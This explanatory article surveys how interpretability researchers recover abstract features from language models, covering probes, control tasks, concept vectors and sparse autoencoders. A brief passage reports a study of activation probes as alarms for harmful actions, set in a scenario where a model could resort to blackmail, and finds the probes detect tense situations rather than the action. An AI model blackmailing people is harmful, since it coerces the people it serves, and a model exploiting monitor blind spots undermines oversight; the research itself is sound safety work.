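# Abstract features inside language models: how they are recovered and whether prediction needs them

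## What is an abstract feature inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some of these numbers track simple properties, such as the identity of the last word. Others track properties that aren't stated in any single word, such as whether a review is favourable, whether the subject of a sentence is plural, or which city a passage describes. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, call properties of this second kind abstract features. They disagree about how to find these features, how much to trust the results, and whether a model needs them to predict text.

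*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, April 2017) describes a well-known early case. The researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews solely to predict the next byte, which in English text is nearly always the next character. The network read each review one byte at a time and carried forward a state of 4,096 numbers, one for each of its units. Although the training included no labels for good and bad reviews, one unit tracked the difference. Applying a single cut-off to that unit's value separated favourable from unfavourable IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier with access to all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

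The unit responded to more than individual happy and unhappy words. OpenAI's public account of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), traces the unit's value through the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film". The value dropped after "lost" and shifted by a larger amount at the end, although "in the film" carries no sentiment of its own. The unit also affected what the network wrote. When Radford and colleagues held it at +1, the network generated praise, and at −1 it generated complaints, some with a kind sentence mixed in.

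From the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88%, they concluded too strongly that this one unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. That information was spread across the network, and the unit was only the most compact place to read it. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the classifier without the unit as an input. Accuracy on the IMDB reviews fell from 92.28% to 91.77%, still above the 91.46% they got from the unit alone. They then drew 100 units at random, a thousand times, and most of the draws gave a better classifier than the sentiment unit did.

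The network was an LSTM, a design since replaced by the transformer, and it was tiny by present standards. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that sentiment also appears in a range of later language models, where a single direction in the activations mostly captures it.

### From text to a list of numbers

Current models read tokens instead of characters. A token is a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rare one. At each position in the text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually followed, usually by minimizing the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over a large amount of text. The review network of 2017 reached 1.12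 bits per byte, which means it gave the true next byte a probability of about 46%, as a geometric average.

Inside a transformer, each token starts out as a vector, or list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part copies in information from earlier positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately and contains the neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, applies a nonlinear function and outputs a single number.

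Neither part overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the residual stream after layer i is

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the output of attention, m(i) is the output of the MLP and r(0) is the vector with which the token started. An activation, in the sense that matters most below, is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one position. At the position of "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", the residual stream begins as a vector for the word "cabinet" and nothing else. A few layers later it can also carry the information that the subject of the sentence is plural, because attention has brought that in from "keys".

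Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show how one reads a feature from them. Suppose the activation is h = (2, −1, 3), and suppose that plurality corresponds to the direction d = (0.6, 0, 0.8), a fixed vector of length 1. To find how far h extends along d, multiply the matching entries and add up the results:

h · d = 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6.

This sum is the dot product, and it measures the strength of the feature in that activation. For another activation, (−1, 4, 0.5), the dot product is −0.2, so plurality is almost absent. Any single entry would distinguish the two activations less reliably, because the feature is spread across the first and third entries.

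A researcher can use the same arithmetic to change the feature's strength. Adding 2d to h gives (3.2, −1, 4.6) and raises the strength from 3.6 to 5.6, which is called steering. Subtracting 3.6d from h gives (−0.16, −1, 0.12), whose dot product with d is zero. This is called ablating the direction, and it leaves the part of h at right angles to d unchanged.

A single neuron is a special case of a direction, such as (0, 0, 1), that picks out only one entry. Whether a single entry is meaningful depends on the part of the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. No such operation acts on the separate entries of the residual stream. If one rotated all its axes and adjusted the weights to match, the computation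 would be the same, so a feature there can lie along any direction.

Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition, the still unproven hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions by using partly overlapping directions. For years, most of the field therefore believed that examining neurons one at a time would not be enough.

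### What makes a feature abstract

A feature is a property of the input or its context that the model's activations represent. Barez and colleagues also require the structure in the activations to be causally relevant, meaning that strengthening or suppressing it changes the model's behaviour. The looser definition is more convenient here because it leaves open whether the model uses the property, which is much of what researchers argue about.

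An abstract feature responds to a property in the same way across different wordings, languages or topics. For example, one hypothetical unit fires on the word "Paris", equally strongly whether it refers to the capital of France, Paris Hilton or the city in Texas. Another fires on "the city on the Seine where the Louvre stands", on the same description in Russian, and on a tourist's account of climbing the Eiffel Tower, but not on mentions of Paris, Texas. Only the second unit represents the French city, but the two could look identical on a casual inspection because most sentences about that city contain the word "Paris".

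Telling them apart therefore requires sentences in which the wording and the property vary independently. One can hold the property fixed and vary the words, as with the descriptions of Paris, or hold the words nearly fixed and vary the property. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did both for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each emotion, they had the model write short stories in which a character feels it, averaged the activations over those stories, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This gave them one direction per emotion. They then measured activations along these directions on messages that evoke an emotion without naming it, such as "My dog passed away this morning after fourteen years together" for "sad".

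Their other test used a template, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and changed only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The strength of the emotion directions changed with the dose. A detector for emotional words would not respond this way, because the words stay the same. A detector for large numbers could still pass this test, which is a reason to use several kinds of test.

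Abstraction comes in degrees, and the sentiment unit's network had less of it than its fame suggests. Donnelly and Roegiest appended the word "Wonderful" to short film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and classified them again from the network's final state, using all its units. Accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance, whereas a person takes "Wonderful" at the end of a scathing review as sarcasm. When they averaged the state over the whole review instead, accuracy stayed at 89.13%. So the network did represent the review's sentiment as it processed the text, but its final state depended heavily on the most recent words.

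### Decodable, used, needed, required by the task

People mean different things when they say that a model "has" or "represents" a feature. Grammatical number is a good example for separating these meanings because English marks it plainly. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A model that matched the verb to the last noun would wrongly produce "is".

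The weakest claim is that grammatical number is decodable, meaning that it can be read out of the activations. To test this, a researcher records the activation at "cabinet" in many such sentences and trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict from it whether the subject was singular or plural. If the probe also succeeds on sentences with nouns absent from its training data, the information is present at that position. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, since the number of letters in "keys" might be just as decodable and has no bearing on the verb.

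Showing that the model uses number requires an intervention. A researcher changes the activation at "cabinet" from plural to singular, disturbs as little else as possible, and checks whether the model now prefers "is". Arora and colleagues ran a related test on the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They took four sentence templates, one of them built like the cabinet sentence ("The secretaries near the cars"), and for each they paired sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They used 300 pairs per template to select the neurons that most influenced the gap between the logits of the two verb forms, then tested the selection on 40 further pairs. With about 200 neurons selected, they could fix every other MLP neuron at its average value and the model kept nearly its full preference for the correct verb. When they fixed those 200 instead and left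 the others free, the preference almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the model uses number, though only for four rather rigid templates. It also suggests that neurons can be useful units of analysis, although the test needed a set of about 200 rather than a single neuron for "plural".

A model can use a feature without needing it. It needs number if it predicts text worse without it. To test this, a researcher removes number from the activations and checks whether the average penalty on the next token rises. The test should use ordinary text, and removing a random direction should do much less harm. A model might pass the test for use and fail this one if it held number in two places, or if a later layer could retrieve it again from "keys". *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing one direction for pleasantness lowered three models' accuracy at classifying sentiment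 by between 5 and 37 percentage points, while removing random directions barely changed it. That result shows an effect on classifying sentiment, not on predicting words. Similarly, in the 2017 case, neither Radford's team nor its critics reported whether the network got worse at predicting characters without its sentiment unit.

The last claim, that the task requires the feature, is about the text rather than any particular model. It means that no predictor could do as well without tracking grammatical number. Take a simplified corpus in which "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" are equally common, and the next word is always "is" after the first and "are" after the second. A predictor that cannot tell the two apart does best by giving each verb a probability of one half, which results in a loss of one bit per verb, while a predictor that tracks number can reduce that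 loss to zero. The difference is less clear in real English, since "had" fits both subjects and writers make mistakes, but one could estimate the loss from a large body of text without examining a model. For sentiment, Radford and colleagues only guessed that knowing it probably helps to predict the characters in a review, because it is such an important part of the review, and they called the question open.

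The claim about the task does not establish what a model contains. A weak model may never learn a distinction that would improve its predictions. Avoiding the one-bit penalty also does not require a single direction that means "plural", because an enormous table listing every noun phrase with its verb would avoid it just as well without containing any abstract feature.

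## How does a probe show that a model encodes a property?

To show that a property is decodable, researchers train a probe to predict it from a model's activations. Training the probe doesn't change the model's weights. According to Barez and colleagues, this work peaked between 2016 and 2019, when researchers probed for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

### From labelled texts to a score for each layer

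To probe for grammatical number, a researcher collects sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" and labels each singular or plural. The two labels should be about equally common, because if nine in ten openings were plural, a probe could score 90% by always predicting "plural".

The researcher then runs each opening through the model and saves one activation, such as the residual stream at "cabinet" after layer 10. The researcher trains a classifier to predict the labels from most of these activations and tests it on the rest. Testing on held-out texts is essential because activations have so many entries that a classifier can fit even random labels. With 200 activations of 4,096 numbers each, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, so a perfect score on the training texts is not evidence that the model encodes the property.

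The last step is to repeat this at every layer. Before layer 1, the probe's accuracy is at chance, about 50%. It rises once attention has copied the number from "keys". Plotting accuracy by layer shows roughly where in the model the property becomes available.

Some properties, such as language, belong to a whole passage, so no single position is the obvious place to look for them. Researchers often average the activations over the passage instead. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that a probe trained on these averages can't distinguish a feature for French nouns from a feature for French verbs, because every French passage contains both.

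### Linear probes and differences of means

Most probes are linear. For a property that is either present or absent, the probe computes

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights with one entry for each entry of h, b is a single number, and p(h) is the probability that the property is present. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −log p over the training texts, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The probe answers "present" when w · h + b is above zero. For a property with many values, such as part of speech, a matrix A replaces w and the probe becomes softmax(Ah + b), which gives every value a probability.

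The weights w are themselves a direction in activation space. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes this direction as the one at right angles to the boundary between the two classes. It also gives a simpler recipe that needs no training at all, which is to average the activations with the property, average those without it, and subtract:

d = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it).

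Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the mean activation is (0.9, 0.4) with the property and (0.1, 0.2) without it. The direction d is the difference between these means, (0.8, 0.2), and an activation's score is its dot product with d. A classifier also needs a threshold, and the natural choice is the score of the point halfway between the two means. That point is (0.5, 0.3), which scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46. A new activation (0.7, 0.1) scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. This is above 0.46, so the classifier labels the property as present.

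The two recipes can give different answers. If the second entry also varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the property, an activation without the property might come out as (0.2, 1.6). Its score is 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48, just above the threshold, so the difference of means wrongly classifies it as having the property. A trained probe would give the second entry less weight because it is unreliable. With a weight of zero on that entry, the threshold falls to 0.4 and the activation scores 0.16, so the probe classifies it correctly. But a trained probe can also more easily fit accidental patterns in a small training set, which is why many researchers still use the difference of means.

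### Probes for trees and for single neurons

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tried to read out a whole parse tree, the diagram that shows which word in a sentence depends on which. In "The keys to the cabinet vanished", the word "keys" hangs directly from "vanished", one step away in the tree. "Cabinet" stands right beside the verb in the text, but it is at least two steps away in the tree. Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix B, the same for all sentences, that would make distances between activations match distances in the tree:

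tree distance between words i and j ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

The matrix discards everything in the activations that has no bearing on the tree, and the expression on the right is the squared length of what remains. Squaring allows the distance to match the number of links. If each link in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem two words three links apart lie at a squared distance of 3. After training B on sentences with known parses, Hewitt and Manning joined the closest words in new sentences into a tree and compared it with the linguists' parse. They found such a matrix for ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, but the simpler representations they used as baselines did much worse.

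Later studies both extended and weakened this result. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, reported that a multilingual model keeps tree distances in roughly the same part of its activation space for different languages, as one would expect of an abstract feature. But Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested syntactic probes on grammatical sentences with meaningless words, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The probes did worse on these sentences with every model. They still beat the baselines in most cases, but by much less. So some of what looked like syntax was knowledge of which words tend to go together, such as a verb and its usual objects.

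Gurnee and colleagues instead used sparse probes, which they limited to at most k neurons from a layer. With k = 1, the probe uses the single neuron that best predicts the property. Trying every set of k neurons quickly becomes impossible as k grows, so they kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the property. They then searched these for the best set of k neurons, exactly for small k and approximately for larger k. They did this for over 100 features in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

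In the early layers, many features were spread across several neurons. For example, several polysemantic neurons responded to the compound "social security", and only their combination picked it out. This fits the superposition hypothesis. In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as whether the text was Python code, though they had no method that could show conclusively that a neuron responds to only one thing. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but some features gained a neuron of their own as models grew, while others split into finer features.

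Limiting a probe to k units has held up better than the hope of finding one neuron per feature. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons for verb agreement. Researchers have also applied the same limit to the units of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They disagree about how these probes compare with ordinary ones.

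### Concept vectors from recursive feature machines

The largest recent study of this kind covers properties much vaguer than grammar. Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin released *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Science* on 19 February 2026. They searched open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, for 512 concepts in five classes, which MIT News lists in *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*: fears (of marriage, of buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods ("detachedly amused"), places that a speaker prefers (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace). For each concept, they recorded the model's activations on about 100 prompts that relate to it and 100 that don't.

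To find a direction, they used an algorithm called a recursive feature machine. It begins with an ordinary prediction method, kernel ridge regression, which scores a new activation by comparing it with all the training activations and giving more weight to those nearby. At first, every direction counts equally when the algorithm measures what is nearby. It then works out, at each training activation hᵢ, the gradient ∇f(hᵢ), which is the direction in which the prediction f changes fastest. From these it builds the matrix

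M = average over i of ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ,

the average gradient outer product. In the next round, the algorithm uses M to measure distance, so that differences along directions that affected the prediction count for more and other differences count for less. After several rounds, it keeps the version that predicts best and takes the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the prediction varied most overall. This is the concept vector.

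The matrix M preserves information that a plain average of gradients would lose. If the prediction rises along a direction in one region and falls along it in another, the two gradients cancel in an average but not in M. However, M doesn't show which way along the direction the concept increases, so one has to set the sign afterwards by checking which end goes with the positive labels. If f is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, and the concept vector is the weight vector of a linear probe. The recursive feature machine uses a nonlinear predictor but still produces one direction per concept and layer.

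UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that the search used fewer than 500 samples and took less than a minute on one graphics processor. The team couldn't apply the method to closed commercial models such as Claude because it requires access to the activations.

The researchers also built predictors on the concept representations to detect hallucinations (false or made-up statements) and toxic content. These predictors were more accurate than language models that judged the same outputs by reading them. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), however, reports that asking the model about the text was a reasonable baseline, and that probes on activations beat it by a wide margin only when they had enough training data. When computing time allowed, the best option was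 to put a question about the property into the prompt and then probe the activations.

Beaglehole and colleagues also report that concept representations transfer well between human languages, and UC San Diego lists Chinese and Hindi among the languages in which the method worked. This is better evidence of abstraction than a high score in English, because a vector that tracked only the English words in the training prompts would not work in a Hindi conversation.

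*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), which compares recursive feature machines with four simpler methods, derives its concept vectors from samples with and without an added prefix. If only the positive samples have a prefix, a direction that separates the two groups could partly represent whether the prompt begins with an instruction, and that would also carry over to Hindi. Giving the negative samples a different prefix of similar length would remove much of this problem.

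### What a high score can hide

A probe can also succeed by computing a property that the model never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. For example, a large neural network could be trained to parse sentences from raw word vectors, but its accuracy would be evidence about the network and almost none about the source of the vectors.

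Even a small probe can rely on memorizing the usual label for each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk". A probe for parts of speech might learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb". It would then label "walk" correctly in most sentences without any information about the word's role in them, but mislabel it in "a long walk", where it is a noun. Since most words have one usual part of speech, such errors barely lower the probe's accuracy on a test set of ordinary text.

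Correlated properties are harder to rule out. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of probing for "is a politician". If the data contain only the names of politicians and of other people, the researcher can't tell whether the probe has found a feature for politicians or one for anything political, which would also respond to "the Democratic Party". If the data instead contrast politicians with random words, the probe may find a feature for people in general. The negative examples therefore have to include both non-political people and political things that aren't people. The researcher can also get some clues from the errors. If a neuron fires on nearly all the politicians but also on much else, the model may represent something broader than the label, or the neuron may be polysemantic. If it fires only on politicians but misses many of them, the feature may be narrower than the label.

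A probe used as an alarm for harmful actions may only be detecting the situations in which they tend to occur. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether readings from inside a model can identify a harmful action before the model takes it. They tried three methods on three families of models and got negative results with all three. One test used emotion directions in Google's Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. A probe that has learned to recognize tense situations will score well on a test set where those situations usually lead to harmful actions, but it will be of little use for distinguishing a run that ends in harm from another run of the same situation that doesn't.

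### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might become an adverb and "quickly" a plural noun, and kept that label wherever the word occurred. They called this a control task. Context is useless for it, and no rule of grammar connects one word's label with another's. The only way to do well is to recognize each word and remember its label. A probe that does well on the real task and badly on the control task is what they call selective:

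selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, using English newspaper text and 45 parts of speech. They trained both linear probes and small MLP probes, which have a layer of hidden units between the activation and the answer.

| Probe in Hewitt and Liang | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
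| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the large MLP could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo organizes words by part of speech. Shrinking it to 10 hidden units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12 points on the random one. Dropout, the most popular way at the time to keep probes simple, didn't reliably help. Even the linear probe could memorize many arbitrary labels, scoring 71.2% on the random task.

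Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one appears to represent a property best. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe on both part-of-speech tagging and the control task.

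Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to using random labels as the comparison because the control task doesn't resemble language. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best possible solution is to memorize each word's label, so the control task measures memorization. It's unclear why the difference between a probe's performance on tagging and on the control task should equal the model's contribution.

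*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its method trains a prompt so that the language model itself answers, instead of using a separate classifier. This reached 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. Another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. Selectivity was probably misleading because it relies on the false assumption that a model's activations can't help with random labels. A label that depends only on the word is easier to learn from activations that identify the word clearly, so a high control score may be partly due to the model.

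*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how hard the labels are to predict, by counting the bits needed to send them all to someone who already has the activations. When the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the sender can replace most of them with a short description of the pattern. Random labels have no pattern, so the sender has to encode each word's label separately, even if a large probe would eventually predict both kinds of labels equally accurately. This measure also avoids the tuning needed to make an MLP probe selective.

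Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcuts a probe could take in their data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, taken along a chain of written reasoning, to predict which activations help to recover an answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by learning only where in the chain an activation came from. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. A stricter control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that position can't be used to tell them apart. The real probes beat this stricter control in all 50 cases, so position doesn't explain their results. The average margin in AUROC, the chance that a randomly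 chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

### Decodable by which probe?

Random labels expose a probe that memorizes words, but not one that detects a correlated property. A probe meant to detect "politician" might actually detect "political", and it would still pass the control because the model does represent that property. Only the choice of texts can separate the two properties. A convincing probing study therefore combines a simple probe, a control for the obvious shortcut, and test texts in which the property varies independently of the properties it usually occurs with.

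A probe that passes all these checks shows that a simple function can read the property from a given layer, on texts like those in the test. The function has to be simple because a complicated enough one could compute the property from the text itself, so its success would show little about the model. If a linear probe scores at chance, the model may still store the property at another position, or in a form that no single direction captures.

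A good score also doesn't show that later layers read the property from the direction the probe found. Training selects the direction that best predicts the label, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose the number of the subject affects two directions at "cabinet", but later layers use only the noisier one to predict the verb. The probe would favour the cleaner direction and have high accuracy, but changing the activation along that direction would not change the verb. Testing what the model uses requires an intervention, as in amnesic probing, which erases a property from the activations and measures how the model's predictions change.

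## How can features be found without naming them in advance?

A probe can find only the concepts that someone has thought to label. Beaglehole and his colleagues, for example, had to list 512 concepts before they could search for them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a feature in a small language model for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which few researchers would have thought to list. When active, this feature makes the model more likely to predict nouns such as "denominator".

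Researchers can find features without naming them in advance by using dictionary learning, which starts from a large collection of unlabelled activations. They look for a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that adding up just a few of them approximately reproduces any one activation. They examine what each direction responds to only afterwards. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to neuroscience in the 1990s, when researchers decomposed natural images in this way and found that the elements matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well.

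### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network with a single hidden layer. It takes in an activation h with n entries and tries to output the same activation again. In between, it computes a list z of m numbers, one for each latent, where m is usually several times larger than n. The encoder produces this list:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c).

Here W is a matrix with one row of weights for each latent, b and c are lists of constants that training also adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each latent therefore works rather like a linear probe, but without labels. The decoder then builds the reconstruction ĥ:

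ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i and zᵢ is how strongly that latent is active. Training minimizes the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared length of the difference between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. Without it, a network with more latents than entries could copy activations perfectly in countless ways, most of which use a large share of the latents at once and mean nothing. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that number stays the same when a weight changes slightly, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the weights.

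To train the autoencoder, a researcher saves activations from one place in the language model, as for a probe, but uses much more text. The autoencoder starts with random weights. For each batch of activations, it computes z and ĥ, and gradient descent adjusts W, b, c and the directions to lower the loss.

Training commonly goes wrong in two ways. The network can halve the penalty without changing the copy by halving every zᵢ and doubling the length of every dᵢ, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Some latents also stop activating on any input. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these dead latents to match activations that the dictionary was reconstructing badly.

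It is harder to tell whether the finished dictionary is good. Bricken and colleagues found no single measure of quality that satisfied them, so they relied on a mixture of reconstruction error, how often latents fired, tests on toy models with known features, and reading examples.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a model stores three features in activations with only two entries, along three directions of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart:

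d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

This is a small example of superposition. Suppose also that the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder and that all the constants are zero. Each reading is then a dot product, with negative values set to zero.

If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU removes the interference by setting the negative values to zero, so the readings are 2, 0 and 0. The encoder has recovered the one active feature exactly, although the directions overlap.

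If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The encoder identifies the right features but gives half their strength, because each direction points partly against the other. If all three features are active with strength 1, they cancel, and no method could recover anything from the resulting activation of (0, 0).

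So the scheme works well only if features are rarely active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when one feature is active, another is also active only about 2% of the time. If each is active half the time, that figure rises to 75%, and most readings are wrong.

The penalty distinguishes between descriptions that are equally accurate. Because the three directions add up to zero, (2, 0) equals both 2d₁ and 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Both have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so the loss is lower for the description with one active feature.

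Giving the encoder different directions from the decoder's wouldn't correct the halved readings here. To read the first feature correctly when it occurs with either of the others, the encoder's direction for that feature must not respond to d₂ or d₃. But d₁ = −(d₂ + d₃), so it wouldn't respond to the first feature either. A slower algorithm that searches for the sparsest combination of features for each activation would correctly give 1, 1 and 0. Bricken and colleagues avoided such algorithms partly because they might recover features that the language model itself can't access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like the model's own MLP layers, so it should be about as good at separating features as they are.

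### The two studies of 2023

Two teams applied sparse autoencoders to language models at about the same time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 entries. Their encoder and decoder used the same directions, as in the example.

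Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They then trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations of those neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. They examined one autoencoder with 4,096 latents most closely. Of these latents, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million.

One of the remaining latents responded to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share was 25% where the latent was barely active and 98% where its activation strength was above 5. No single neuron responded in the same way, and the one whose activity correlated best with the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

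Bricken and colleagues had picked this latent because it was easy to check, so they also needed to test typical ones. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of strengths, because many neurons that respond to several things look consistent at the top of their range. He rated 412 ranges of strength from 162 latents and neurons. His ratings took into account how confident and specific his explanation was, and whether it fitted both the text and the tokens that the unit made more likely. The median was 12 for ranges of latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The difference is large, but it rests on one rater, who was also an author.

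These early dictionaries contained few abstract features. One of the larger ones had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. This is partly to be expected from a one-layer model, and Anthropic later found much more abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. But it also follows from the method, because training favors any direction that helps reconstruct activations using few latents at a time, whether that direction represents a mood or an apostrophe.

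### Better ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly features are active, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature is active with strength 2, so the activation is 2d. The loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the autoencoder gives a strength of 1.8, because lowering z slightly from 2 reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. Gated autoencoders reduce the problem by computing separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

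TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty. They keep the k largest readings, set the rest to zero and minimize only the reconstruction error. This removes the shrinkage, and the researcher chooses k directly instead of searching for a good λ. But every activation gets the same number of latents. With k = 2, readings of (5, 3, 0.4, 0.2) sensibly become (5, 3, 0, 0), but (4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (4, 0.3, 0, 0), and the 0.3 is probably noise. A variant, BatchTopK, shares the latents across a batch of activations, so complicated activations can use more than simple ones. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold, because otherwise the reading for one text would depend on which other texts were in the batch.

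JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary. Each latent has its own learned threshold θ, and the autoencoder leaves readings above θ unchanged and sets the others to zero. With thresholds of 0.5, the two lists above become (5, 3, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 0). The penalty is the number of active latents, so it doesn't reduce their strength. Neither that number nor the threshold gives a usable gradient, so training uses an approximate one, which adds settings to tune.

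Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann, Nabeshima, Karvonen and Nanda introduced in 2025, address a different fault. In a large dictionary, specific latents tend to replace general ones on the inputs that both should cover. If one latent stands for "animal" and another for "dog", the autoencoder can use one fewer active latent on texts about dogs by including the animal part in the "dog" direction. The "animal" latent then doesn't activate on those texts, which makes it an unreliable sign of whether a text is about an animal. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to reconstruct the activation several times, for instance from its first 1,000 latents alone, then from its first 4,000, then from all of them. Because the early latents must also reconstruct the activation without the later, more specific ones, training favors keeping them general.

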